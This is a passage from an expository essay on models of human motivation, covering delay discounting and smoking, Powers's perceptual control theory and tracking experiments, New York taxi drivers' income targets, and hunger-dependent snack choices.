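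The connection was weaker for other kinds of behaviour. Cannabis users did not consistently discount more than other people. Across 16 studies of preventive care, such as vaccination and taking prescribed medicine, the average correlation with discounting was 0.04. Discount rates for money predicted smoking better than discount rates for health did. In questions about hypothetical illnesses, some people preferred to be ill sooner and get it over with, so a single discount function is unlikely to fit every kind of outcome.

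Steep discounting could lead people to smoke, or smoking could make them discount more steeply. Discount rates predicted which young people would start smoking and which quitters would relapse, which suggests that steep discounting comes first. But former smokers' discount rates did not differ significantly from those of people who had never smoked. In one trial, smokers in a programme to reduce their smoking discounted both money and cigarettes less steeply after five days, while a control group didn't change. In another experiment with 30 smokers, those who had gone at least 13 hours without a cigarette discounted more steeply than those who had smoked as usual. Nora's discount rate would probably have been different in December, in February and on her first day without cigarettes, and a model that gives her one k for life can't represent such changes.

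The correlation looks smaller in later work. In *Steep Delay Discounting and Addictive Behavior* (2017), Michael Amlung and colleagues combined studies that measured how much people used or how severe their addiction was, instead of comparing addicts with controls. The average correlation was 0.14, so differences in discounting accounted for about 2% of the variation in use or severity. Comparing extreme groups tends to make a relationship look stronger than it is across the whole range.

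Experiments that change discounting are better evidence of whether it affects smoking. In 2016 Jeffrey Stein and colleagues asked smokers to vividly imagine events in their own future. The smokers then discounted money less steeply and worked for fewer puffs in the laboratory. This fits the idea that discounting affects smoking, although imagining the future may also have distracted them or reminded them of their reasons to quit.

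### The packet and the habit

Even a strong correlation would not show that hyperbolic discounting causes relapse. Story and colleagues point out that relapses often follow a return to places where a person used to take the drug, and that a discount function does not take location into account. They also describe women who said, about a month before giving birth, that they would rather avoid a spinal anaesthetic, but who often changed their minds during labour. The pain was worse than they had foreseen, which could explain the change without any discounting.

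They propose that two systems in the brain contribute to the value of an action. One plans by imagining consequences. The other stores a value for each action according to how rewarding it has been in the past, and doesn't represent the consequences at all. The total is a weighted average of the two. Suppose that Nora's planning system gives the cigarette and abstaining a value of 3 each, so that she is indifferent when she thinks about it at home. In the café, the packet brings in the stored values, which are 3 for smoking and 0 for abstaining, because the habit system has never experienced better health. If planning has a weight of 70%, the totals are

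smoke: 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 3 = 3.0

abstain: 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.1

In the model, Nora smokes even though both systems discount exponentially at the same rate. The model also explains why temptation gets harder to resist with years of practice, which a fixed hyperbola does not. But Story and colleagues present it to show that such a mechanism is possible, and they did not fit it to data on relapses.

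Ainslie replies that researchers have repeatedly tried to make ordinary people unable to change a response by having them practise it many times, and have mostly failed. He adds that addicts have to be inventive to keep up an illegal habit, which is hard to reconcile with mindless repetition. This second point applies better to heroin than to a cigarette that someone lights while talking on the phone.

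The flight attendants are harder to explain with a theory based only on stored habits. A smoker three hours into a flight has the same habits whether the flight has one hour left or ten, but craves more when landing is close. Story and colleagues' model could allow for this through its planning system, which takes the landing time into account. An experimenter could test the accounts on people like Nora by keeping the packet in view and changing only when, or whether, they could smoke. If Ainslie is right, craving should fall as soon as people are sure that they can't smoke. If the packet triggers craving by itself, they should crave a cigarette even when they're sure they can't have one.

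## A hand keeping a cursor on its mark: perceptual control theory

Ainslie explains Nora's choices by future rewards. William Powers's perceptual control theory starts instead from the present gap between what a person perceives and the level at which they try to keep that perception. The best evidence for the theory comes from a task in which nobody has to wait for anything or give anything up.

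In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) sat people at a screen and gave them a stick that pivoted near the elbow. The stick moved a cursor, a short bar of light, up and down against a fixed grid of dots, and the person tried to keep the cursor level with the middle row for a minute. A computer added a smoothly changing random number to the cursor's position, so the cursor drifted unless the hand compensated. The person could detect this disturbance only through its effect on the cursor. A critic had suggested that people were memorising Powers's earlier, regular disturbances, so he switched to random numbers that would repeat only after 37,000 hours.

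### The loop

Let p be the position of the cursor as the person perceives it, o the position of the hand and d the disturbance. The hand and the disturbance add up to the cursor's position:

p = o + d

The hand in turn depends on how far the cursor is from its reference value, r, which is where the person tries to keep it:

o = G(r − p)

G is the gain, which says how strongly the hand responds to each unit of error. Each equation contains the other's result, so we have to solve them together. Putting the second into the first gives p = Gr − Gp + d, and therefore

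p = (Gr + d) / (1 + G)

Suppose the person wants the cursor at zero and the disturbance pushes it up by 10. The result depends on the gain:

| Gain | Cursor | Hand |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10.00 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 1.00 | −9.00 |
| 30 | 0.32 | −9.68 |
| 99 | 0.10 | −9.90 |

With a gain of 99 the cursor is off by only 0.1, because the hand has moved 9.9 the other way. Powers estimated that practised people have a gain of at least 30 in this task, so they cancel about 97% of the disturbance.

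The person sets the reference value. When Powers asked people to hold the cursor at another position of their choice, they did so just as accurately. With r = 5 and a gain of 99, the same disturbance leaves the cursor at 5.05 and the hand at −4.95. An experimenter can ask someone to use a particular reference value but can't set it directly. Powers thought psychologists had missed this because engineers' diagrams show the reference value as an input to the machine, and psychologists took it for a stimulus.

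### Reading goals from movements

If the person controls the cursor well, the hand's movements are a mirror image of the disturbance. Powers found that the correlation between the two was normally above .99 in absolute value. The correlation between the hand and the cursor was usually below .1, even though the person could detect the disturbance only by watching the cursor.

The equations above don't fully explain that second figure. In them, the hand's position is an exact multiple of the cursor's error, so the two should correlate perfectly. But Powers's data suggested that the hand responds to the accumulated error, so the current error determines how fast the hand moves, not where it is. Over a long run, the position of anything that wanders back and forth within limits is uncorrelated with its own speed, so the hand's position is uncorrelated with the error. Small random movements hide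 the relationship further. An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, lists the lack of any reliable statistical relationship between input and output as the theory's first prediction. That prediction holds for a person who responds to accumulated error or whose movements vary somewhat at random, but it does not follow from control alone.

An observer who recorded only the hand would conclude that the person wanted to move it at random. Powers also asked people to move the cursor up and down in a slow rhythm. With no disturbance, the hand moved in the same rhythm. When he added a disturbance, the cursor kept to the rhythm but the hand made large, irregular movements. The person's goal had not changed, but it was now visible only in the cursor's movement.

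The strength of a response can mislead an observer too. If the computer doubles the hand's effect on the cursor, the person needs to move only half as far to cancel the same disturbance. They look half as responsive, although nothing about them has changed. In one experiment Powers made the hand's effect up to three times as large at the edges of the screen as in the middle, and most people didn't notice. When he plotted the hand against the disturbance, he got a curve that he could calculate in advance from the computer program alone. A psychologist could mistake this curve for a law of human behaviour, when its shape came from the apparatus.

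### Testing for the controlled variable

Powers's alternative, which he calls the test for the controlled variable, is to guess what the person is trying to keep steady, disturb it, and see whether they cancel the disturbance. In his demonstration, the screen showed four cursors, each with its own disturbance. The stick moved the first and third cursors in one direction and the second and fourth in the other. The person picked one cursor without saying which and held it still.

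To find it, Powers worked out how much each cursor would vary if the hand and the disturbance moved independently, and compared this with how much it did vary:

S = 1 − √(expected variance / observed variance)

Suppose the hand and the disturbance each have a variance of 100. If they were independent, the cursor's variance would be 200. If its actual variance is only 2, then S = 1 − √(200/2) = −9, and the cursor moves a tenth as much as expected. Powers typically got values between −4 and −9 for the chosen cursor. For the others, S fell between −1 and 1 in short runs and came close to zero in ten-minute runs. When he covered the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard, the person lost control of it, but covering the other cursors had no effect.

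The hand's movements could correlate at up to .8 with those of a cursor the person was ignoring. An observer who tried to identify the controlled cursor by choosing the one that moved most closely with the hand would therefore tend to pick the wrong one.

People can control more than the position of a single object. Richard Marken, a psychologist who has worked on the theory for decades, explains in *The Study of Living Control Systems* that a controlled variable is typically a function of many physical variables. Powers asked people to keep some other aspect of the four cursors constant. Most were baffled at first, but they eventually learned to keep two cursors level, three in a straight line, or three at a fixed angle. In 1986, Marken gave six people two game paddles and asked them to keep three cursors a constant distance apart. S averaged about −11 for the distances and only about −1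 for the two cursors that the paddles moved, so the test identified the distances as the controlled variable.

Experimenters can also use the test to correct their first guess about what a person controls. Researchers had generally assumed that people following a moving target control its vertical distance from the cursor. In 2014 Marken moved the target's track further to one side of the cursor's, which changed the visual angle between them but not the vertical distance. People tracked less accurately as the sideways separation grew. A model that controlled the angle reproduced this decline, but one that controlled the vertical distance did not.

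To run the test, the observer has to think of the right variable, disturb it and know how the person's actions affect it. In a laboratory, the experimenter has programmed the variable, the disturbance and the effect of the person's actions. Someone who has only a record of another person's past actions can't run the test unless the record happens to include suitable disturbances.

### How well the model predicts people

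*An investigation of the proof-of-concept for a perceptual control approach* (Parker, 2018) reviewed the 13 studies, with 53 participants in all, that had simulated people's tracking with Powers's type of model. Six of the studies reported the correlation between the simulated cursor and the real one, which ranged from .961 to .999.

These figures overstate the model's success. A practised person keeps the cursor very close to the target, so any model that tracks well will produce a cursor close to theirs. In 1989 Marken and Powers reversed the effect of the handle during a run. People's cursors moved away from the target for about half a second before they reversed their movements and recovered. The control model's cursor had a correlation of .95 with the person's, but the target's position already had a correlation of .91 with it. So most of the apparent success came from the person's skill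 at the task, and the model added only the improvement from .91 to .95.

Comparisons with rival models are more informative. In 1999 Thomas Bourbon and Powers compared a control model with two models in which the target's movement directly causes the hand's movement, with no feedback. All three could follow a target that moved in a regular pattern. One rival failed when the target's speed became unpredictable, and the other failed when the researchers added a disturbance to the cursor, because it could not detect that the cursor was in the wrong place. The control model followed the target every time. In 2013 Marken found that a control model and a model without feedback did equally well on a reaction-time task in which feedback could play no part, but that the control model did better when feedback mattered.

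But these competing models were weak. Parker judged that the researchers had not fully specified the feedback-free models in two of the three comparisons. A model that can't detect a disturbance is bound to fail when there is one. The results show that people use feedback, but they don't show that Powers's loop is the best feedback model.

In most of the 13 studies, the researchers scored the model on the same runs they had used to fit it. Parker says in one place that three studies used new data and in another that four did. These include the most impressive results. Bourbon and colleagues fitted a model to a person's tracking of a target that moved at constant speed, then predicted how the same person would track other targets a year later, some of them irregular and with a disturbance added. Bourbon later did the same after five years, as the only participant. The predictions were very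 accurate both times.

Parker and colleagues ran the largest study, with 20 people, in 2017. They fitted a model to each person's first block of runs and tested it on runs a few minutes later and a week later. A person's own model predicted their later runs better than a model built from everyone else's data. The reference value differed from person to person and stayed about the same over the week, and including it improved the model's fit. Some people apparently keep aiming slightly off the target, even though they are told to align the cursor with it.

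One very close fit deserves much less weight. In 1989 Powers moved the cursor as he pleased, then used the recording to work out what reference value the model would have needed at each moment. When he ran the model with those values, its movements correlated with his own at .998. But with a separate reference value for every moment, the model could have reproduced almost any movement, so it had the same defect as the function that gave the value 1 to whatever Ben did.

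The samples are small. By Parker's count, an author was the only participant in five of the studies. One of them is the 1978 paper, although Powers writes in it about what "most subjects" did. The models usually had only two or three adjustable parameters, so overfitting is probably a smaller problem than the choice of people and tasks.

### Is the perception an average?

In the 2010 proposal on LessWrong, the quantity that people keep near a reference value was a time-averaged measurement of experience. A running average is easy to define. Each time a new measurement x comes in, the average a moves part of the way towards it:

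a ← a + (x − a)/τ

The number τ sets how slowly the average changes. With τ = 4 and one measurement a day, the latest day has a weight of a quarter, and each earlier day counts three-quarters as much as the one after it. This is like exponential discounting applied to the past.

Suppose Maya likes to have two hours of company a day and has had that for months, so her running average is 2. She then spends three days alone, and the average falls to 1.5, then 1.13, then 0.84. To bring it back to 2 in one day, she would need about five and a half hours of company. If she cared only about each day's level, she would want her usual two. A model that uses the running average therefore predicts that people make up for what they have missed.

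The tracking equations contain no such average of perception, but two passages in Powers's 1978 paper come close. One is his analysis of an animal that must press a lever n times for each pellet of food. He treats the average rate of food as what the animal controls. If it keeps the rate at 2 pellets a minute, it will press 20 times a minute when n = 10 and 40 when n = 20. If an experimenter also drops in a free pellet every two minutes, the animal needs only 1.5 pellets a minute from the lever, and with n = 10 it will press 15 times a minute. At two free pellets a minute, it will stop pressing. Powers says these predictions agree with what experimenters have seen, but he reports no measurements of his own and doesn't say over what period the animal averages.

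The other is a slow filter on the output. Powers needed it because the loop goes wrong if we calculate it in separate steps. With a gain of 99 and a disturbance of 10, the hand would first jump to −990. The cursor would then be at −980, so the hand would jump to 97,020, and so on. To prevent this, Powers let the hand move only a fraction K of the way to its calculated position at each step:

o ← o + K · [G(r − p) − o]

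With K = 0.01, the hand goes straight to −9.9 and stays there. With K = 0.02, it swings between 0 and −19.8 forever. Parker found this type of slow output, which engineers call a leaky integrator, in six of the models in the review.

This formula is a running average with K in place of 1/τ, but it averages the command to the hand rather than the perception. As long as r stays constant and the equations are linear, the two are mathematically equivalent, so a person who responds slowly to the current error behaves exactly like one who responds at once to a running average of what they perceive. We therefore can't tell which is being averaged from tracking data of this kind, or from Maya's behaviour if she made up for her lost company.

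The person on LessWrong had good reason not to recognise the phrase "correcting time-averaged perceptions", because it is an interpreter's description of Powers. His theory allows a person to control an average, as the lever example shows, but doesn't require it. Some of his later interpreters go further and hold that higher-level goals always involve perceptions averaged over longer periods. Evidence of a filter that operates within a one-minute run doesn't show that one operates over a week. Other researchers have proposed running averages for other reasons. Killeen (1994), in *Mathematical Principles of Reinforcement*, used one to model an animal's short-term memory for its own responses, based on how quickly the animals learned.

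### Control as the minimising of error

A defender of fixed utility functions can reply that the person with the stick has one. Let the person lose utility as the square of the cursor's distance from r, and also as the square of the hand's distance from its resting position:

U = −(p − r)² − o²/G

The best position for the hand is where moving it slightly makes no difference to U. Since the cursor moves one unit for each unit the hand moves, this gives 2(p − r) + 2o/G = 0, which rearranges to o = G(r − p). This is Powers's equation for the hand. A high gain means that the person minds error much more than effort.

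This function stays the same when the disturbance changes, and it predicts where the hand will go, so it isn't an empty redescription like the one that assigned a 1 to whatever the person did. The tracking results are therefore compatible with a fixed utility function over what the person perceives, as long as the reference value stays constant, but they count against one applied to the hand's movements alone.

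The two descriptions still differ in how the person finds the best position. A maximiser who calculated that position would need to know the disturbance and how the stick affects the cursor. Someone using Powers's loop needs neither, because they keep moving in whichever direction has been reducing the error. When Marken and Powers reversed the stick's effect on the cursor, people moved the wrong way for half a second, as we would expect if they were following a rule that had stopped working. The utility function correctly describes where they ended up, but not the half-second of movement in the wrong direction.

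Some goals don't look like correcting an error. A contributor to Closed Loop, a periodical about control theory, objected that keeping things steady is incompatible with top performance in sport. A high jumper wants to get as high as possible. One can answer that the jumper has an unreachable reference value, say three metres, so that every extra centimetre reduces the error. This answer works, but it makes control theory harder to distinguish from a theory in which the jumper maximises height.

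### Looking ahead

The loop corrects errors after they occur, so it should lag behind a moving target. People do lag by about a fifth of a second when the target moves irregularly, but the lag almost disappears when it moves in a smooth, repeating wave. Many researchers have concluded from this that the brain builds a predictive model of the target's movement.

*Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback* offers a simpler explanation. If the target is at 10 and moving at 20 units a second, a person with a delay of a fifth of a second can perceive it as being at 14 and control that perceived position. Simulations of this type matched people's tracking of the smooth wave, while control of the plain position was enough to explain their tracking of irregular targets. So the theory can include some foresight as part of perception. But projecting a target's motion a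 fifth of a second ahead is very different from judging how one would feel about a cigarette next March. A person who must choose now between two distant outcomes can't wait to see which leaves the smaller error. The theory therefore needs a way to predict and compare outcomes, which is why the 2010 proposal added Ainslie's discounting to it.

### From cursors to jobs and meals

In a tracking task, the experimenter tells people what to control, gives them one way to control it, and lets them see the result continuously. Someone choosing a job may have a dozen aims, makes the choice a few times in her life, and waits months to find out how it went. A model that fits tracking data with a correlation of .99 could be useless for job choices.

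Powers's lever example is closer to ordinary choices, and control theory and economics are already hard to tell apart there. An animal with perfect control would eat the same amount however many presses each pellet took, whereas economists expect it to eat less as the number of presses rises. But an animal with limited gain also eats less. Suppose its target is r pellets a minute, each pellet takes n presses, and it makes G presses a minute for each pellet a minute it falls short. It then eats rG/(n + G) pellets a minute. With r = 2 and G = 100, that is 1.8 pellets a minute at ten presses each and 1 at a hundred. So we can't tell from a fall in consumption whether an animal is controlling its food intake or weighing food against effort.

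The theory also has to explain where reference values come from. Powers proposed that higher control systems set them for lower ones. Marken built a two-level model for his 1986 experiment with two paddles. The upper level adjusted the lower level's target positions, and the model's movements had a correlation of .98 with people's. The model explains why someone who wants the distances equal wants a cursor in a certain place, but not why she wants the distances equal, except that someone asked her to. None of the studies that Parker reviewed had simulated the process by which, according to the theory, people acquire new goals and skills.

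Powers's test could still be applied outside the laboratory. Suppose Joe spends about ten hours a week with friends, and a new project at work adds three hours a week of company that he enjoys just as much. If he controls his total hours of company around a reference value with high gain, he should spend about three hours less with his friends. If he just enjoys company and has free time to fill, he might cut back by an hour or not at all. To test this, someone would have to measure Joe's hours of company before and after a change he didn't choose.

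## Taxi drivers deciding when to stop work

Taxi drivers come close to providing the test Joe would need. A driver's potential hourly earnings change from day to day for reasons outside his control, and his records show every fare. In New York, a driver typically leases a cab for a twelve-hour shift at a fixed fee, keeps the fares, and goes home when he likes. If he steers the day's takings towards a reference value, he should stop at a different time when his hourly earnings change.

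Suppose Sam, a taxi driver, aims to earn $200 a day. He stops after 10 hours when he earns $20 an hour, and after 8 hours when he earns $25. Standard theory predicts that he would work longer at the higher rate. One day's earnings barely affect his lifetime wealth, so an extra dollar should be worth as much to him after a good day as after a bad one, and he should drive until the effort of another hour outweighs the pay. For example, if after h hours he would need h²/5 dollars to make another hour worth the effort, he should stop after 10 hours at $20 an hour, because 10²/5 = 20, and after about 11.2 hours at $25.

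Economists summarise this with an elasticity, the percentage change in hours for each 1% rise in hourly pay. It is −1 for Sam with his target and +0.5 without it. With the target, he makes $400 in 18 hours over the two days. He would make $410 in the same 18 hours if he drove 8 on the bad day and 10 on the good one.

### Dividing by hours

Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997), in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, compared drivers' daily hours with their average hourly earnings in three samples. The elasticity of hours with respect to hourly earnings was significantly negative in two of them, meaning that drivers worked less on days when they earned more per hour. Among inexperienced drivers it averaged about −1, as if they stopped each day once they had earned a fixed sum.

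Hourly earnings are the day's takings divided by the hours worked, so an error in the recorded hours affects both variables when hours are compared with hourly earnings. Suppose a driver always works 10 hours and takes $200, but his paper record sometimes shows 8 hours and sometimes 12.5. His hourly earnings then appear to be $25 on the "short" days and $16 on the "long" ones. An economist using these records would calculate an elasticity of exactly −1, even though the driver's hours never changed.

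Camerer and colleagues knew about this problem, which economists call division bias, so they replaced each driver's own hourly earnings with a prediction based on what other drivers earned that day. This removes one driver's recording errors but not influences that all drivers share. For example, if most drivers want to be home early on the night before a holiday, the few cabs still out may earn more per hour. Hours would then be short and hourly pay would be high, even though nobody stopped because of an earnings target.

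In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?*, the economist Henry Farber (2005) avoided the division by studying how the chance that a driver would stop work after a trip depended on his hours and takings so far. Hours mattered much more than takings. After eight and a half hours, 10% higher takings raised the chance of stopping by an estimated 1.2% of its usual value, but the data were compatible with anything from a 2% fall to a 4.4% rise. With so few shifts, Farber could neither establish nor rule out an income target.

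Farber (2008), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply*, then allowed each driver's income target to vary from day to day. He found that drivers might have targets, but the targets varied so much and so unpredictably that they were of little help in predicting when a driver would stop. Most shifts ended before the driver reached the target.

### Falling short hurts more

Crawford and Meng (2011), in *New York City Cabdrivers' Labor Supply Revisited*, used Farber's data to test a model based on the work of the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, who proposed that people compare an outcome with what they recently expected. Crawford and Meng estimated each driver's expected income and hours from his other shifts, treated both as targets, and concluded that the data supported the model.

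In it, a driver can miss his target or go past it. He is loss averse, which means that falling short of the reference level by a dollar hurts more than exceeding it by a dollar pleases. Suppose that each dollar below $200 counts for 1.5 to Sam and each dollar above it for 0.5, with the same cost of effort as before. Ignoring the limit on his lease, he would work these hours:

| Pay per hour | No target | Always stops at $200 | Loss averse around $200 |
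|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $15 | 8.7 | 13.3 | 10.6 |
| $20 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| $25 | 11.2 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| $30 | 12.2 | 6.7 | 8.7 |

At $15 an hour, the loss-averse driver stops at about $159, because the extra weight he puts on falling short of his $200 target doesn't outweigh his tiredness. Between about $17.50 and $25 an hour, he stops at the target. At $30 he goes past it, and his hours rise with his pay again.

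The economists studying taxi drivers take their reference point from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, rather than from perceptual control theory. For a plain controller, being $60 over the reference value is as large an error as being $60 under it, so it has no reason to keep driving for $30 an hour once it reaches that value. A loss-averse driver still wants the extra money, though less urgently, and weighs it against the effort of earning it.

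### Every taxi trip in New York

Electronic meters had replaced the handwritten records by the time of Farber's third study, *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2014). Farber obtained data on every trip from 2009 to 2013 and worked mainly with a random sample of 8,802 drivers and about five million shifts.

If a driver's target depends on what he expects to earn, only surprises can make him behave like a target earner. He knows that some hours and weekdays pay better, and his target is higher at those times. Farber calculated that the hour, weekday, season and holidays accounted for 77% of the variation in average hourly earnings, and lasting changes such as a fare increase for another 11%. Drivers could not have foreseen the remaining 12%, so targets could explain their responses to at most that share of the variation.

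Farber also tested a popular application of the 1997 result, some researchers' suggestion that taxis are scarce in the rain partly because drivers earn more, reach their targets early and go home. He found that hourly earnings were no higher in the rain. Cabs had passengers for 4.8% more of the time but covered 2.4% fewer miles with them, presumably because of slow traffic. There were 7.1% fewer cabs on the road, but the drivers who left could not have reached their targets sooner than usual. He thought they probably disliked driving in the rain.

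Drivers generally worked longer when hourly pay was higher, whether or not they could have expected the higher pay. New drivers with low elasticities were more likely to leave the trade, and those who stayed soon learned to work more when pay was high. This may help explain why Camerer and colleagues found the most negative elasticities among inexperienced drivers.

Some evidence for targets remained. About a third of day-shift drivers and a seventh of night-shift drivers had negative elasticities. In the version published in 2015, Farber also re-examined whether drivers stopped after each trip, and found that stopping depended strongly on hours and, on average, at best weakly on income. But the effect of income differed between shifts. By a later calculation from his figures, 10% higher takings raised the chance of stopping by 9% on day shifts and by less than 1% on night shifts.

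### A dollar from this morning

All these studies treated a dollar earned in the first hour of a shift like a dollar earned in the last. Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, estimated the effects of earlier and later earnings separately, using more than 170 million trips from 2013. Hours and earnings rise together during a shift, so a crude adjustment for hours can make tiredness look like an effect of income. To avoid this, they compared trips that ended within ten minutes of the same point in a shift, and adjusted for the driver, time, place and weather.

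After eight and a half hours, a driver who had just dropped off a passenger stopped work 13.2% of the time. An extra $26, or 10% of his takings, raised that figure by 3% of its value, to about 13.6%. When the extra money had come in the eighth hour, the effect was about 10%:

| Hour in which the extra $26 came | Rise in the chance of stopping |
|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 3.6% |
| 6 | 4.9% |
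| 7 | 7.9% |
| 8 | 10.2% |

A fixed daily target predicts the same figure in every row, and the standard model predicts no effect in any row. The effect is modest, though. Ten more minutes of work raised the chance of stopping by more than 7%, so time worked also mattered a good deal.

Thakral and Tô considered whether drivers stop after a good hour because they expect a bad one, but good hours tended to be followed by more good hours. Drivers might also stop because they had worked harder to earn the extra money, so Thakral and Tô also estimated the effect using only the part of earnings that they could predict from the speed of nearby cabs. The estimates became noisier, but the most recent earnings still had a strong effect. The effect was not confined to beginners or drivers short of cash, and drivers who owned their cabs responded more strongly than the rest.

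Their explanation is that the target adjusts during the shift, but slowly. After each trip,

new target = θ × old target + (1 − θ) × what he now expects to earn today

The target stays fixed when θ = 1 and moves immediately to the new expectation when θ = 0, in which case the driver behaves as the standard model predicts. Thakral and Tô estimated θ at 0.84 per trip. They calculate that the target adjusts for about 40% of a surprise within an hour and 90% within four hours.

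Suppose a driver's target is the $270 he expects to take in that day, and a lucky trip in the morning brings in an extra $30. His target rises as he comes to expect the extra money. After an hour it has risen by $12, so he is $18 closer to it than he would have been without the lucky trip. After four hours it has risen by $27, and he is only $3 closer.

### Compared with a running average

The rule for the target has the same form as the running average in the tracking models, with 1 − θ in place of 1/τ, but it averages a different quantity. In the 2010 proposal on LessWrong, the reference value is fixed and the person averages recent experience. In Thakral and Tô's model, the driver compares his actual total with a reference value that averages his recent expectations.

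For surprises within one shift, this difference hardly matters. By Thakral and Tô's formula, the driver's distance from his target is

what he originally expected to earn in the rest of the shift − (0.84 × latest surprise + 0.84² × the one before + …)

A running average of the surprises gives them the same relative weights, so a controller that worked less whenever this average was high would also respond most to the last hour and very little to the morning. We therefore can't tell from the pattern in the table whether drivers average their experience or their target.

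A lasting fare increase could distinguish the two ideas. A driver who kept a running average of his takings at a fixed reference value would work less for as long as fares stayed high, while one whose target followed his expectations would work less only until the target caught up. Orley Ashenfelter, Kirk Doran and Bruce Schaller studied New York's fare increases of 1996 and 2004 and, by Farber's account, found an elasticity of −0.2. A fixed dollar target would imply −1, so the result fits a moving target better, but it also fits the standard model, in which people who become permanently better off may choose to work a little less.

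The adaptive target improves prediction only slightly. Thakral and Tô fitted their models to batches of 150,000 decisions. The average log-likelihood, which is higher when a model gives more probability to what drivers did, was −27,295 without a target, −27,061 with one that stayed fixed during the shift, and −26,859 with an adaptive one. These differences are statistically decisive, but the typical probability that the model gave to a driver's actual decision (the geometric mean) rose from 83.4% without a target to 83.6% with an adaptive one. The rise is small because drivers carry on after most trips, which any of the models can predict. Adding a target for hours improved the fit further, though drivers who had to be home by a certain time would also appear to have such a target.

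### Who is still at work

Bessone and Pugliese (2021), in *Can income targeting be explained by dynamic sample selection?*, show that the same pattern can arise among workers who have no income target. Suppose 100 rested people and 100 tired people are at work. If the next half-hour pays badly, 50 of the tired people leave, and if it pays well, everyone stays. In the half-hour after that, 10% of the rested people and 40% of the tired people still at work go home, whatever they have earned. So 30 of the remaining 150 people (20%) leave after bad pay, and 50 of 200 (25%) leave after good pay. Good pay appears to make people stop because it kept more tired people at work, and they are more likely to leave in the next half-hour.

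Thakral and Tô allowed for lasting differences between drivers, but a driver may also vary from day to day, for example after sleeping badly. Bessone and Pugliese looked for the effect among 452 people who did data entry in Chennai, India, and could leave when they wanted. A computer switched their pay at random, about every half-hour of typing, between a low rate and one four times as high. The usual analysis seemed to show income targeting. High rates in the previous four sessions raised the chance of quitting by a total of 4.3 percentage points, and recent sessions mattered most.

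The researchers then looked only at people who had just worked through a low-paid session. Anyone who stays for low pay late in the day is probably not very tired, whatever the earlier sessions paid. In this group, earlier high pay no longer made people more likely to quit.

This counts against targets in Chennai, but less strongly than it first appears. About 3 of the 4.3 points came from the session immediately before, and the method can't measure that session's effect because everyone in the comparison had low pay in it. Bessone and Pugliese's second test covers that session. On some days workers received a bonus for staying until exactly five o'clock, so few left early, and past pay had no overall effect on how much they typed or how long they rested. It is still unclear whether selection explains the New York results. The researchers could not apply their correction there because nobody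 records how much taxi drivers expect to earn in the next half-hour.

### Other workers, and money nobody earned

Evidence from other places and jobs is mixed. Thakral and Tô list studies that found negative elasticities for taxi drivers in Singapore, pear packers in California and swordfish fishermen in Hawaii, and studies that found positive ones for taxi drivers in Stockholm and lobster fishermen in Florida. When Ernst Fehr and Lorenz Goette raised the pay of bicycle messengers in an experiment, the messengers worked more over the month but fewer hours on the days they worked.

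Keith Chen and Michael Sheldon found in 2015 that ride-hailing drivers were less likely to stop while prices were surging. This rules out models in which drivers ignore what the next trip pays, but it is consistent with a slowly adjusting target, because drivers with such a target also prefer to drive when an hour pays more. A ride-hailing platform could run a better test, since it can vary drivers' rates at random and see what each driver would have earned by staying.

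A study of bicycle-taxi drivers in Kenya comes closest to Powers's test for the controlled variable. *The Daily Grind*, by Pascaline Dupas, Jonathan Robinson and Santiago Saavedra, reports that drivers became abruptly more likely to quit once they had earned the cash they needed that day. If they were controlling the cash in their pockets, they should also have quit early when given money. The researchers gave some drivers random payouts, but these did not change how much they worked, so cash in hand fails the test. The drivers may instead be keeping track of what they have earned.

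### What a stopping time says about leisure

An economist who assumes that drivers have no target can estimate the value of an hour's rest from when a driver stops, because the next hour's pay should then equal the cost of the effort. For the loss-averse Sam, this estimate is wrong on most days. When he stops after 8 hours at $25 an hour, the economist concludes that another hour off is worth $25 to him, but under the cost of effort assumed earlier, it is worth 8²/5, or $12.80. When he stops after 10.6 hours at $15 an hour, the economist concludes that it is worth $15, but it is worth about $22.50. The economist therefore infers that Sam values rest less after the longer day, when he actually values it more.

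Observing more days of the same kind would not correct the economist's mistake. The economist might decide that Sam values his leisure more on busy days, and could find a value of leisure for each day that fitted his behaviour perfectly. Even someone who knew about the $200 target would have to decide whether it reflects what Sam wants. If he has $200 of rent due, the extra weight he puts on a shortfall is part of what he wants. If the target is just a habit, he might be glad to learn that he could earn more in the same total hours by going home early on bad days and working longer on busy ones.

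## Snacks chosen hungry or full: motivation that depends on the body's state

Sam's $200 target may be only a habit, but a body must maintain its levels of energy, water and salt to survive. Food is worth more to someone whose energy is low, and eating makes it less appealing. An experimenter who offers people snacks can therefore vary both how hungry they are when they choose and how long they wait for the snack.

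### Fruit or chocolate in a week's time

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to people at work in Amsterdam and analysed the choices of 200 of them. The healthy snacks were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were Mars bars, Snickers bars, crisps and borrelnoten (peanuts in a crunchy coating).

Each person chose one snack for delivery in a week. Some chose just after lunch, when most people are full, and others late in the afternoon, when most are hungry. The researchers told each person at which of these times the snack would arrive, so that the person could predict how hungry they would be. A week later the researchers came back with plenty of every snack and asked each person which one they wanted now. They didn't mention the first choice, and they told people who felt obliged to repeat it that they could have any snack.

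Each row of the table covers 50 people. The last column follows from the numbers who switched.

| State when choosing | State when eating | Unhealthy, a week ahead | Unhealthy, on the day |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 42% | 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

The first two groups would both be hungry when the snack arrived, but the people who were also hungry when they chose were 22 percentage points more likely to ask for an unhealthy snack, even though their hunger a week earlier should have made no difference. Among those who would be full when the snack arrived, the difference was 16 points. People also allowed for their future hunger. Expecting to be hungry raised unhealthy choices by 36 points among people who were hungry when they chose and by 30 among people who were full.

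On the day itself, unhealthy choices rose from about half to 83%. Of the 99 people who had planned to eat fruit, 70 took an unhealthy snack instead, while only 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. Misjudged hunger can't explain all of this, because people also switched when they were in the same state both times. In the group that was full both times, unhealthy choices rose from 26% to 70%.

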